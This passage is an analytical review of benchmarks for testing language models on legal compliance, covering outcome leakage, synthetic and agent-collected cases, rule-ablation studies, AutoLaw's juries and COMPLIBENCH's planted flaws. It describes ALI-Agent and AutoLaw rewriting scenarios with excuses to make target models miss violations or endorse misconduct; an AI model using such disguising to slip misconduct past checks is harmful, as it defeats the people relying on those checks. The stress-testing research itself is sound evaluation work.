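Two legal experts who received the same descriptions and summaries scored about 51. A program that used only 200 phrases therefore did better than the experts, who read the whole text. The program was trained on about 32,000 labeled claims, so it also had information about which results were common.

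The program could reach most of its score using only the 200 phrases, but it did almost as well without them, so the rest of the text must contain much of the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that legitimate signals remain once the leakage is gone. But much of the leakage may still be there, in phrases that DeepSeek did not flag or in the choice of facts.

That possibility is hard to dismiss, because the list of phrases is unreliable. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. The list also seems to include phrases that don't reveal the outcome. The researchers give "unauthorised deduction from" as an example of leakage that pointed to a win, but "unauthorised deduction from wages" is a standard type of claim, and a worker would use the phrase before any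 decision. It may predict success only because such claims often succeed.

### Where PrivaCI-Bench gets its cases

Compliance benchmarks that use published decisions can inherit this leakage. They also need examples of lawful conduct, which are harder to find, because authorities mostly publicize violations. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, combined several sources:

| Part | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable | Origin |
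|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 | Real court cases |
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | 0 | Prohibited: court cases and enforcement records. Permitted: privacy policies and synthetic stories |
| AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 | Synthetic stories |
| Other American law | 11 | 58 | 0 | Real cases listed by the American Civil Liberties Union |

For the AI Act cases in PrivaCI-Bench, GPT-4o wrote a story for each possible combination of answers to an online compliance questionnaire, and the questionnaire supplied the verdict. A later paper, *Context Reasoner* (2025), describes 6,348 PrivaCI-Bench cases as "real", although these stories make up nearly half of the benchmark.

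In the GDPR part, only the prohibited cases come from enforcement actions. A model could therefore score well by distinguishing accounts of investigations from companies' descriptions of their own practices, which requires no knowledge of the GDPR. A better test would include investigations in which the authority cleared the company.

The "permitted" labels are also weaker than the "prohibited" ones. Li and colleagues treat the privacy policies of large companies as permitted because the companies wrote them carefully to meet legal standards, but no authority had approved them. One of the two collections of policies, OPP-115, dates from 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect.

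The mix of verdicts also affects the scores, because a model that always answered "prohibited" would be right 76% of the time on the GDPR test set that Li and colleagues used for ContextLens. That share depends on which cases authorities pursued and published, so it doesn't measure how often companies break the law. An authority with a limited budget has reason to concentrate on clear or serious violations, and a company that nobody reported may never appear in its records.

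A model that looks precise on enforced cases may raise many false alarms elsewhere. Suppose a model detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of lawful conduct. On the GDPR test set, about 94% of its reported violations would be real. If a company used the same model to screen its own projects, and 5% of them broke the law, only 20% of the reported violations would be real:

0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.20

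Civil cases that reach judgment may be selected in the opposite way. In Priest and Klein's 1984 economic model, disputes go to trial mainly when the sides disagree about who will win. Clear cases settle, so judgments overrepresent uncertain ones. Cases drawn from court judgments could therefore be harder than the average dispute, while cases drawn from fines are easier.

Real cases are not consistently easier or harder than synthetic ones. GPT-4o-mini judged 92% of the real GDPR cases in PrivaCI-Bench correctly but only 74% of the synthetic AI Act cases, whereas Privacy Checklist found real HIPAA cases harder than synthetic ones. Part of the gap in PrivaCI-Bench arises because the AI Act cases have three about equally common verdicts, while the GDPR cases have only two.

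### How an agent found 106,009 cases

*OmniCompliance-100K* is much larger. Its researchers split 74 laws and company policies into 12,985 rules, then had an AI agent based on xAI's Grok-4.1 search the web for cases about each one. The agent planned several searches per rule, looked for results on official or authoritative websites, summarized what it found, and discarded cases that did not fit.

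The agent's instructions define a case broadly. For each rule, the agent must provide 8 to 10 real-world examples, which may be fines, investigations, scandals, compliance successes or examples of good practice. If it finds no exact match, it should use "closely analogous" examples. It should give a link if it knows one, and otherwise a search term or a description. The agent also decides whether each example "violates" or "complies" with the rule.

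This explains how thousands of "AI Act cases" can exist so early in the Act's enforcement. In 2025, the PrivaCI-Bench researchers wrote that no AI Act cases were available, which is why they generated their own. OmniCompliance-100K has 11,205. The number of cases for each law closely follows the number of examples the agent had to find, not the amount of enforcement:

| Law | In effect | Rules | Cases | Cases per rule |
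|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Since 2018 | 667 | 6,065 | 9.1 |
| AI Act | In stages since August 2024 | 1,245 | 11,205 | 9.0 |
| EU Data Act | Mostly since September 2025 | 609 | 5,490 | 9.0 |
| California's SB 53, on AI safety | Since January 2026 | 166 | 1,501 | 9.0 |

The paper's only AI Act example is ROBORDER, an EU-funded project that developed border surveillance technology between 2017 and 2020. The agent labeled the project as complying with the Act's ban on real-time facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places. ROBORDER ended four years before the Act came into force, so nobody can have assessed it under the Act at the time. At best, the label is the agent's estimate of how the Act would have applied to the project.

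In the SB 53 example, the agent labeled the French company Mistral AI as violating the California law because the documentation for a model released in late 2023 gave few details about safety testing. California did not adopt the law until September 2025. The passage that Mistral supposedly violated also only explains why the state needs reporting duties and does not impose any.

Other examples in the paper are based on real penalties. One describes a 200,000 yuan fine for a Tencent reading app that collected too much personal information. The dataset therefore mixes official findings with analogies, and a single score does not distinguish them.

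To check the data, three doctoral students in computational linguistics rated how relevant 2,220 cases were to their matched rules, giving an average score of about 92%. These ratings do not show that the events happened as described or that the verdicts are right. For example, a case about police use of facial recognition is highly relevant to the AI Act's ban whether its label is "violates" or "complies".

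#### Why a small model beat Grok-4.1

Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, averaged a macro-F1 of 88.62% on these cases. Grok-4.1 scored 85.60%, even though it had found the cases, written them up and labeled them. The researchers conclude that small models can be good enough to deploy widely, but they do not explain the result. Size and general ability seem to matter little here, since the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.94%.

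One explanation is that the descriptions reveal the outcome. The agent had to use neutral words and keep the outcome in a separate field, but it knew the outcome when it wrote each description. The rule in the Tencent case forbids collecting information unrelated to a service, and according to the description, the app "gathered data unrelated to core functionalities". The ROBORDER description mentions "avoiding prohibited law enforcement" uses. A small model can recognize such wording as well as a large one.

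A second explanation is that stronger models lose points for reasonable answers that conflict with doubtful labels. A model with the correct effective date for SB 53 might not classify Mistral as a violator, and the test would score this as an error.

The prompt may also have affected the results. The published version tells the model to judge the case from "the following case background and rule", but it has a place only for the background. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the models did not receive the rule, and the test measured how well they could predict the verdict from the background alone. The paper includes no experiment that measures how much each of these factors contributed.

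### Taking the rule away

If a description gives away the verdict, a model should do about as well without the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this on 3,946 cases from OmniCompliance-100K, covering 20 laws, policies and other sets of rules. They gave five models a rule and a scenario, without the outcome, and had them answer "compliant" or "non-compliant". They then repeated each question with the rule altered in one of three ways:

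- They deleted the rule.
- They swapped it for a rule from a different area, such as a financial rule in place of a privacy rule.
- They negated it by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". They did this only for rules that contain those words.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Verdicts changed by deletion | By swapping | By negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
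| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The four general-purpose models were right about 90–92% of the time, and deleting the rule changed only 5–8% of their verdicts. Two of them became slightly more accurate without it. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter trained on a fixed list of harmful topics, answered "compliant" almost every time, so its stable verdicts are weak evidence about how it uses rules.

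The most surprising result is that negating the rules made the general-purpose models reverse their verdicts in at most 13.5% of cases. A model that applied the supplied rule should reverse its verdict often. For example, if "must inform users" becomes "must not inform users", a company that informed its users goes from complying with the rule to violating it.

But the prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, about 50 words. In the AI Act example from OmniCompliance-100K, headings and numbering take up a third of that space. When the important part of a longer rule came later, the models could not have used it or detected a change to it.

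The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity in the four general-purpose models that separates compliant from non-compliant cases, then measured how much it shifted when they altered the rule. The average shift was between 13% and 23% of the pattern's usual strength. The rule therefore had some effect on this pattern, though a model could also represent the rule in ways the measurement missed.

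#### Easy cases

The low figures could have three explanations: the scenarios make the verdict obvious, the models already learned the rules in training, or their answers don't depend on the rules they receive. The first has the strongest support, much of it from an earlier study by the same team. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tried to separate compliant cases from violations in OmniCompliance-100K using methods with no legal knowledge. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random compliant case and a random violation in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

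A program that only counted words reached 0.896, and 0.931 when the researchers removed the rule from the text. Another method scored the compliance cases using the activity pattern that separates positive from negative film reviews in a small Llama model. It averaged 0.914 and reached 0.938 for the AI Act. The descriptions of violations in this dataset apparently have a negative tone similar to that of unfavorable film reviews.

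Removing the statement of the outcome from the text lowered the score of the team's own detector, which reads a model's internal activity, only from 0.968 to 0.952. As in the tribunal study, the rest of the text still contained clues to the outcome.

Expert labels do not prevent descriptions from revealing the outcome either. A word-counting program reached 0.957 on the expert-scored documents of AIReg-Bench, possibly because GPT-4.1 mini's wording made the weak documents easy to spot.

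#### Rules known from training

If a model learned the GDPR during training, deleting the text from the prompt would change little, and the model could still be applying the law. Relying on what the model learned in training would be a problem for someone checking a new or amended rule, but not for someone checking a well-known one.

One result fits this explanation. Altering the rule changed 13.8% of verdicts on average for a US state law on AI safety, more than in any other area. This appears to be California's SB 53, which the state adopted after all five models were released, so they could not have learned it. But one area out of 20 is weak evidence, and memory can't explain why the word-counting program did so well.

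#### Rules ignored

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues tested whether models use a rule when they need it by looking at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases. Swapping the rule changed 73–78% of the verdicts in these cases, compared with 8–12% overall. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that models follow the rule closely when it matters.

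The control supports a weaker conclusion because it includes only cases in which removing the correct rule changed the verdict. Swapping in another rule also removes the correct one, so a high figure is expected. Some of these cases may also be borderline, so that any change to the prompt would change the verdict. Negating the rule is a better test because it keeps the topic but changes what the rule requires. Negation changed only 33–52% of the verdicts, though with just 31 to 53 cases per model. Removing the rule changed the verdict for all four models in only six cases, so whether the rule is needed seems to depend as much on the model as on the case.

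The control also leaves out the cases in which the rule did harm. The number of these follows from the published figures, because every verdict that changed when the rule disappeared went either from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

| Model | Right only with the rule | Right only without the rule (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 132 | 120 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 187 | 55 |
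| Mistral-7B | 120 | 180 |

Only the largest model clearly benefited from reading the rule. Giving Mistral-7B the rule caused more errors than it prevented. Telling the models to copy out the most relevant clause before answering did not significantly help any of them, even though they then received the full text of the rule.

Llama-3.3-70B's low sensitivity to the rule on OmniCompliance-100K is partly due to the cases in that dataset. On ContractNLI, where the model compares a statement with an excerpt from a contract, altering the statement changed 31.8% of its verdicts, about four times the rate on OmniCompliance-100K. Its verdicts on ContractNLI were correct 78.6% of the time.

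Still, some models neglect the rule even when it determines the answer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested LPG, a model that checks text against policies supplied by the user. LPG identified the relevant clause in 91–95% of cases, but replacing that clause with one that allowed the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

They also built a test in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone reveals the answer. Each set combines two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete recordings within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. In one scenario the company deletes them after 30 days, and in the other after 400. Each rule then makes one scenario lawful and the other unlawful. There is no doubt about the labels because the verdict comes from comparing numbers.

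The word-counting program, which had done so well on OmniCompliance-100K, did no better than chance. Neither did a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters when it had to answer immediately, and it never got all four verdicts in a set right. When it could reason step by step, it got all four right in about 74% of a sample of 40 sets, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. Sadhu and colleagues note that the sample was small and that the model used more computation when it reasoned, so the result shows that the task is solvable but not that reasoning is always necessary.

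Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones that reason before answering may use the supplied rule more reliably. Before relying on a model, a company can check this by presenting the same case under the current rule and under a version that should reverse the verdict, then seeing whether the answer changes.

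## Tests that contain one known violation

The text of a published case may reveal its outcome, and its label can be doubtful. A tester can avoid both problems by inventing the cases. In a single-violation test, the tester picks a rule, has a person or a model write a scenario in which someone breaks it, and treats "violation" as the correct answer.

In *AUTOLAW*, Nguyen, Pham and Sun (2025) built a test of this kind from Singapore law. Some of Singapore's rules are unusually strict, such as the ban on eating on trains, so a model that relies on what is normal elsewhere can make mistakes.

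### How AutoLaw writes its cases

AutoLaw has a language model read each regulation and list the kinds of misconduct it forbids. The model listed 71 kinds across five regulations: 31 from the rules for the rail network, 22 from parking rules, 8 from liquor rules, and 5 each from the rules on chewing gum and smoking. For their first experiment, the researchers selected 25 violations and had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 short scenarios in which someone openly commits one of them.

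Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters then judged the scenarios. Each detected more than 76% of the violations, and Phi-4 detected 97%. The researchers thought the scenarios were too easy to show differences between the models, so they had GPT-3.5 rewrite them up to five times to make a target model miss the violation. In one rewritten scenario, a commuter "sneaks a quick bite of a sandwich" on a train and tries to finish it discreetly. The four models detected between 3% and 52% of the violations in the rewritten scenarios.

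These figures are low partly because the researchers kept only the rewrites that had fooled a target model, 3,150 in all. GPT-3.5 fooled Llama 3.1 in 98% of its attempts. If GPT-3.5 tried all 1,000 scenarios on each model, about 980 of the 3,150 rewrites had already fooled Llama. Llama could then detect the violation in at most 69% of the rewrites, unless it changed some of its answers.

GPT-3.5 also wrote the scenarios to defeat one specific prompt. In a later experiment, models without extra training detected 51–74% of the hidden violations when the prompt set the scene in Singapore and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The 3–52% range therefore measures how well the rewriting worked against the original prompt rather than how often models miss subtle violations in general.

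Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the rewriting method in *ALI-Agent*. Their system has GPT-4 read a model's reply, identify what revealed the misconduct, and rewrite the scenario to hide it better, often by adding an excuse. They tested ten models on Singapore's rail rules. On average, the models agreed with 15.4% of the misconduct when asked about it directly and 42.8% when ALI-Agent wrote the scenarios.

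But the prompt asked whether the model agreed with the scenario, not whether the conduct was legal. A model could side with a passenger who has to eat for medical reasons and still identify the eating as a violation if asked about the rule. The program that classified the replies also counted a refusal to take a position as a failure.

### The sandwich case before a jury of models

AutoLaw is also a method for detecting violations, in which several models vote. Each "juror" is a language model that plays a judge, a lawyer or a prosecutor. Seven models and three roles give 21 possible jurors, from which the researchers drew six at random for each pool. The paper's train example goes through these steps:

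1. The system stores the scenario about the commuter's sandwich, along with the rule against eating or drinking outside designated areas.
2. Six jurors judge the stored scenario. A stronger model, such as GPT-4.1, scores their answers from 0 to 1, and the best three form the jury for similar cases. Here they are Qwen2.5 as a judge, Qwen2.5 as a lawyer and Phi-4 as a prosecutor.
3. A new case arrives. Sarah takes a bite of a sandwich on the train because a medical condition requires her to eat immediately. The system finds the stored scenario that resembles this case most and calls its jury.
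4. Each juror reads the stored scenario as a solved example and votes on Sarah's case. Both Qwen jurors vote "yes", Phi-4 votes "no", and the majority finds a violation.

The text of the law supports the majority. Regulation 14 in Singapore Statutes Online's *Rapid Transit Systems Regulations* (1997) bans eating on railway premises except in designated places and has no medical exception. Sarah might still have a general legal defense, or an officer might let her off with a warning, but neither possibility appears in the regulation.

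The table shows the four datasets that the researchers used to measure detection. The jury results are for five-member juries.

| Dataset | Size | Contents | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit scenarios | 1,000 | Open breaches of Singapore's rules | 76–97% by single models |
| Law-SG | 3,150 | Rewritten scenarios that hide the breach | 3–52% by single models with the original prompt, 85–90% by AutoLaw juries |
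| Case-SG | 58 | Cases from Singapore newspapers | 98–100% by AutoLaw juries |
| Unfair-TOS | 1,137 | Clauses in online platforms' terms of service, labeled for unfairness under EU consumer law | 88–89% by AutoLaw juries |

On Law-SG, randomly chosen juries of five detected only 67–78% of violations, so AutoLaw's selection seems to help a great deal. Voting adds little, since a single selected juror already detected 83–88% and the jurors never discuss a case. Most of the improvement must come from the choice of jurors and the solved example.

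The juror scoring and the solved example both favor the answer "yes". When the stronger model scores the jurors, its prompt states that the scenario contains a violation, which may lead it to give the highest scores to jurors who reported one. The answer in the solved example is always "yes". The selected jurors may be better at recognizing violations, or they may just report them more readily, and detection rates can't show which explanation is right.

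The researchers also tried retrieval, which usually helped, but for one model, Mistral, it gave a lower F1 score than step-by-step reasoning alone. In some cases, the search returned liquor rules for a scenario about an offense on a train. The model correctly found no liquor offense, then concluded that nobody had broken the law.

The model had been asked about any violation of law, but it answered a narrower question. A system could avoid this error by recording "not applicable" for the liquor rules and continuing to search. The researchers instead gave the model the whole list of collected misconduct. That works for five short regulations, but the list for a country's entire law would be much longer.

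### Newspaper cases

The researchers tested AutoLaw on real cases they collected from Singapore newspapers. Single models detected 81–95% of the violations, ordinary majority votes 86–93%, and AutoLaw juries 98–100%.

The paper's appendix lists 58 newspaper cases, but the reported percentages fit a test of 42. For example, 97.62% is 41 out of 42, while 57 out of 58 would be 98.28% and 56 out of 58 would be 96.55%. The paper does not explain the difference. If the test had 42 cases, the best single model missed two and the juries missed one or none, so the juries did better by only one or two cases.

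Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why these cases were easy. The violations were often explicit, as when a man vaped openly on a train, and many reports mentioned enforcement, such as a fine. This is outcome leakage, since a model can infer the violation from the fine. Official statements have the same problem. For example, in a notice about a man who vaped on a train in 2023, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) names both the offense and the fine.

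The researchers nevertheless conclude that AutoLaw is highly effective in realistic scenarios. They also write in their limitations section that real case law often involves several regulations and details that are "difficult to assess, even for legal experts". Both statements can be true only if the newspaper cases are much simpler than most real cases. Newspapers usually report an offense after someone has noticed it, identified the offender and decided what to call it, so the model has little left to work out.

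### The argument for simplifying

A score on a single-violation test is useful for judging real compliance work only if something like the following argument holds:

- To score a model, a tester needs labels that are certain.
- Planting one violation in a scenario makes its label certain.
- A model that detects planted violations will also detect violations in real cases.

Nguyen and colleagues do not make this argument explicitly, and they list their focus on a single misconduct as a limitation, but each premise of the argument can be tested.

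#### Whether scoring needs certain labels

A test can rank models correctly even if some labels are wrong. If a model's true accuracy is a, a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 5% of labels wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86% and one that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, so the better model still scores higher.

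Wrong labels do more damage when a tester wants to study individual mistakes. The model with a true accuracy of 95% appears to make errors in 9.5% of cases, but half of those are correct answers scored against wrong labels. The share of apparent errors caused by wrong labels grows as models improve, so labels known to be correct matter most for testing the strongest models. The first premise is too strong as a general claim but reasonable for diagnosing errors.

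Testers can also get firm labels by checking the values an AI agent enters into a software tool. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) uses this method to test whether agents break EU law themselves. A program compares the values with a rubric based on the law, so nobody has to interpret a written answer. Larger models did not comply more often, and giving models the text of the regulation improved compliance but did not ensure it. The method covers only conduct that shows up in these values, and the benchmark leaves out violations that develop over several steps.

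#### Whether planting a violation makes the label certain

A scenario may not contain the violation that a person or model meant to plant in it. In one Law-SG scenario, a driver parks in a space reserved for season-ticket holders and cannot display a ticket because someone stole the driver's wallet during the visit. The scenario is labeled "violation", for parking without possession of a ticket. The theft was meant as an excuse to hide the violation, but if it happened after the driver parked, the driver had a ticket when parking and may not have committed the violation.

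ALI-Agent changed the facts in a similar way. The rule in its example requires people who find lost property at a station to hand it in. In the first version, a commuter pockets an expensive watch left on a bench. In the second, a commuter takes a designer bag during a festive event, assuming it is a giveaway. The text doesn't establish whether the bag was lost property or a gift.

Three computer science students, none of them a lawyer, checked 200 of ALI-Agent's scenarios, which also covered stereotypes, morality and harmful instructions. They unanimously judged more than 85% to be realistic and faithful to the original misconduct, and at least one student had doubts about each of the others.

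Keeping only the scenarios in which a checking model finds no violation can make labels less reliable. Suppose GPT-3.5 writes 100 scenarios labeled as violations, but five are lawful. The checking model detects 76 of the 95 real violations and correctly clears the five lawful scenarios. If the tester keeps only the cleared scenarios, 24 remain, of which 19 contain subtle violations and five have wrong labels. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 21%. A person needs to check the scenarios after this selection, because a sample taken earlier would underestimate that share.

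A case may also contain violations other than the planted one. HSA (2025) describes a woman who was filmed vaping on a train. Using an e-vaporizer was an offense under the Tobacco (Control of Advertisements and Sale) Act, with a fine of up to $2,000. Officers later searched her home and found pods, and laboratory tests showed that they contained etomidate, an anesthetic. Possessing or using such pods could bring up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine under the Poisons Act. A test based on the video alone would have missed this more serious offense.

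AutoLaw's label for a similar vaping case names a "Prohibition of Tobacco Products Act", which is not the title HSA gives. The mistake does not affect the detection rate, because a model only has to answer "yes", but it would affect scores if the test required models to name the law.

### Planted flaws in customer service dialogues

Planting a violation works better when the tester controls the rules as well as the scenario. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *COMPLIBENCH* for customer service at airlines, health care companies and insurers. Their benchmark is unrelated to the Android test of the same name by Zhang and colleagues.

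The researchers started with real companies' guidelines and had language models write more. They changed some of the guidelines and had a simulated agent follow the altered version while talking to a simulated customer. The tested model receives the original guidelines and the conversation. For each of the agent's turns, the model must name the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent broke it. Because the researchers know which guidelines they altered, they can label every turn automatically.

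The 318 conversations contain an average of 3.7 violations each, so a case can have more than one planted violation. They also contain many compliant turns, so the test can measure both missed violations and false alarms. The table shows results for health care. A compliant turn counts as correct only if the model judges it compliant and names the right guideline, while a turn with a violation counts as correct if the model flags it for any reason.

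| Model | Compliant turns correct | Violated turns flagged | Whole conversations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4% | 94.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 77.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3% | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 87.1% | 88.7% | 45.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on compliant turns, but GPT-5 missed more than four times as many violations. A single accuracy figure for all turns would have hidden most of that difference.

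Yang and colleagues also reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand. The most common error was confusion about a guideline's scope, which accounted for 57.2% of errors on compliant turns and 70.3% of missed violations. In one conversation, the agent transferred a caller to a colleague and then said a polite goodbye. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but its answer still counted as an error on a compliant turn because it applied the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls.

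There were real false alarms too. A customer wanted to cancel a policy "effective today", and the guideline required the agent to record a calendar date. The agent entered that day's date, June 15, 2024, but GPT-5 flagged the date as arbitrary and reported a violation.

These results are good evidence for testing models with planted flaws, because they show which mistakes a model makes as well as how many. However, the researchers deliberately removed overlaps and conflicts between guidelines. GPT-5 still confused the guidelines' scopes, and it might do so more often with regulations that overlap.

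Some of the labels are also debatable. One guideline requires the agent to transfer callers with damaged mobility aids to "a human agent or claims workflow". When a customer reported a damaged wheelchair, the agent itself began taking the details of the claim. GPT-5 counted this as a claims workflow. The label marks it as a violation because no transfer took place, but GPT-5's reading is defensible.

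An altered guideline can also affect later turns. In a health care conversation, the agent followed an altered guideline and announced that all links would arrive through the current call. It later said it would send an upload link to "this call channel", although under the original guideline the link should go through the customer's selected channel. GPT-5 flagged the later turn, but the label is "compliant" because of the earlier announcement. An assessor who holds the agent to the original guidelines could reasonably flag both turns.

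One expert checked a sample of 100 decisions from each of the three models that helped build the airline conversations. The expert agreed with 97% of decisions on whether an altered guideline had changed the agent's behavior, 95% on whether the agent had followed its assigned guideline, and 84% on whether a reply violated the original guideline. The 84% figure is the most worrying because the researchers kept an altered guideline only if the third model found no violation in the resulting reply.

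### Whether skill carries over to real cases

Some skill transfers between planted cases. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,400 airline examples, and its accuracy on whole health care conversations rose from 1.8% to 45.7%. But the same process produced the conversations in both fields, so the model may have learned to recognize the flaws that process creates.

Accuracy is less certain to carry over to different kinds of legal material. Llama-3.3-70B was right about 91% of the time on the compliance cases in OmniCompliance-100K. When Sadhu and colleagues gave it 887 questions from LegalBench, a broad set of legal tasks, it was right only 49.7% of the time, about as often as guessing. Those questions covered American tax law and privacy policies, and the tax questions involve numbers, so they may be harder. Even so, the second score could not have been predicted from the first. The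 first score is also weak evidence that the model can apply an unfamiliar rule, because deleting the rule rarely changed its verdicts.

Real cases also require several correct judgments at once. GPT-5 handled most individual turns in the health care conversations correctly but got only 28.4% of whole conversations right. In *MultiJustice*, the strongest model's exact-match accuracy was 28 points lower on the most complex criminal cases than on the simplest.

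The newspaper cases cannot show that AutoLaw's juries would do well on real files, because many of the reports mention the penalty. A direct test would run the same models on planted scenarios and on real files that omit the outcome, then compare the models' rankings and detection rates across the two. If only the rankings matched, a company could use planted scenarios to choose a model but not to predict how many violations it would miss in real files.

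### Why a test needs lawful cases

The false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases that a model reports as violations, so it can't be calculated if a test contains no lawful cases. Precision can't measure false alarms on such a test either, because every reported violation is real and precision is always 100%. Since every case is a violation, a program that answers "yes" to everything gets a perfect score.

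Testing only on violations can change which model looks best. In the health care dialogues, Yang and colleagues also tested InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, a small model that developers use to rate the quality of replies. It flagged 96.3% of the turns with violations, more than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, but it also flagged 85.7% of the compliant turns.

Nguyen and colleagues recognized the problem when they tested fine-tuning, and added an equal number of cases with the answer "no". They took these from DROP, a reading comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. The example in their appendix describes an American football game. Such passages can reveal that a model always answers "yes", as one version of Llama 3.1 apparently did after the researchers edited it to teach it Singapore's rules. But because a model can distinguish a football game from an offense on a train without applying any law, these passages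 cannot show whether it would wrongly report a violation when a passenger is holding an unopened sandwich.

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a company screens 1,000 cases, of which 20 contain violations. The model detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of lawful cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 violations | 18 | 2 |
| 980 lawful cases | 98 | 882 |

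The model flags 116 cases and is right about only 18 of them, or about 16%. A single-violation test would measure the 90% detection rate but not the 98 false alarms. The model would be a poor basis for automatic penalties, but it could still help reviewers, who would find 18 of the 20 violations by reading 116 cases instead of 1,000.

For half the flags to be right, the model could raise only 18 false alarms, a rate of about 1.8%. Showing that the rate is that low takes many lawful cases. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent lawful cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 1.8%, this chance falls below 5% only after about 165 cases, so seeing no false alarms in 20 lawful cases would be weak evidence of a rate that low.

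### Designs between simple and real cases

A tester doesn't have to choose between one obvious violation and a complete case file. One option is to start with a simple case and add one complication at a time. The train rules offer several:

| Version of the sandwich case | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| A passenger eats a sandwich on a train | Violation of regulation 14 |
| The passenger has a medical reason to eat | Violation of regulation 14, which has no medical exception |
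| Sauce from the sandwich drips onto a seat | Violation of regulation 14 and probably of regulation 15, on soiling |
| The passenger eats somewhere in a station | Depends on whether it was a designated place |
| The passenger drinks plain water instead | Probably a violation, but people dispute it |

If a model gets the first version right and the third wrong, the second provision is the likely cause, because nothing else changed. Comparing different real cases cannot isolate causes this way. Sadhu and colleagues applied the same principle by keeping each case fixed and changing only the rule.

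Even the train rules overlap in ways a tester could miss. In *Working together to keep public transport clean and comfortable* (2026), Yeo, an official at Singapore's Land Transport Authority, answers a letter about passengers who trim their fingernails on trains by citing two rules, one on littering and one on causing nuisance or annoyance. A scenario about trimming fingernails might therefore contain two violations, or only one if the passenger collects the clippings.

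The plain-water version happened in September 2025, when a man filmed himself drinking water on a train beside a "No Drinking" sign. According to Mothership's *Man drinks water on S'pore MRT train as challenge* (2025), people have long argued about whether the ban covers water, and some passengers reported receiving only warnings. The train operator filed a police report (Toh, *Let's be clear, drinking is prohibited in MRT*, 2025). Regulation 14 covers "any food or drinks", and regulation 11 requires passengers to obey signs, so the man may have broken both.

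Adding complications one at a time does not show how they interact. A model might handle a second provision or a missing fact alone but fail when a case has both. Testing every combination of four complications takes 16 versions of each case, while adding them one at a time takes five.

Another option is to pair each violation with a nearly identical lawful case. For example, one passenger eats a sandwich on the train and another eats one in a designated area of the station. The model gets credit only if it judges both cases correctly, so a program that always answers "violation" scores zero and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The two cases must have the same tone and level of detail, or a model could tell them apart by style.

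Near-twins are a much harder test of false alarms than football reports. They are also harder to classify than most of the lawful conduct a company would screen, so the false-alarm rate on them would probably be higher than the rate in practice. To estimate the rate in practice, the tester also needs a random sample of ordinary cases.

Neither design resolves cases on which experts disagree. For these, a tester can score the model against the whole spread of expert opinion. Suppose seven of ten lawyers consider drinking water on the train a violation. The model gives a probability p that it is, and the tester calculates the average squared distance from the ten answers, with 1 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation":

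average penalty = 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

If 70% of experts choose an answer, a model that gives it a probability of 100% gets a penalty of 0.30, one that gives it 50% gets 0.25, and one that gives it 70% gets 0.21, the lowest possible. Scoring against the majority label would instead reward the model for answering 100%. Scoring against the share of experts requires more experts than most studies have. Marino and colleagues had three for each document in AIReg-Bench, so the share who chose a given answer could only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. This method also rewards a model for copying a mistake that most of the experts made.

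A fourth design uses real cases but gives the model only documents from before the decision. The vaping case shows how the right answer can change as evidence arrives:

| Date in 2025 | Evidence available | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| March 13 | Video of a woman vaping on a train | Likely tobacco offense, contents of the pod unknown |
| March 24 | Officers find an e-vaporizer and three pods at her home | Further evidence of possession, pods need testing |
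| By April 4 | Tests find etomidate in the pods | Likely offenses under both the tobacco law and the Poisons Act |

If a tester showed the model only the video and used the final answer as the label, the model would lose points for failing to guess a laboratory result. The tester therefore needs to ask experts to label each date separately, using only the evidence available by then.

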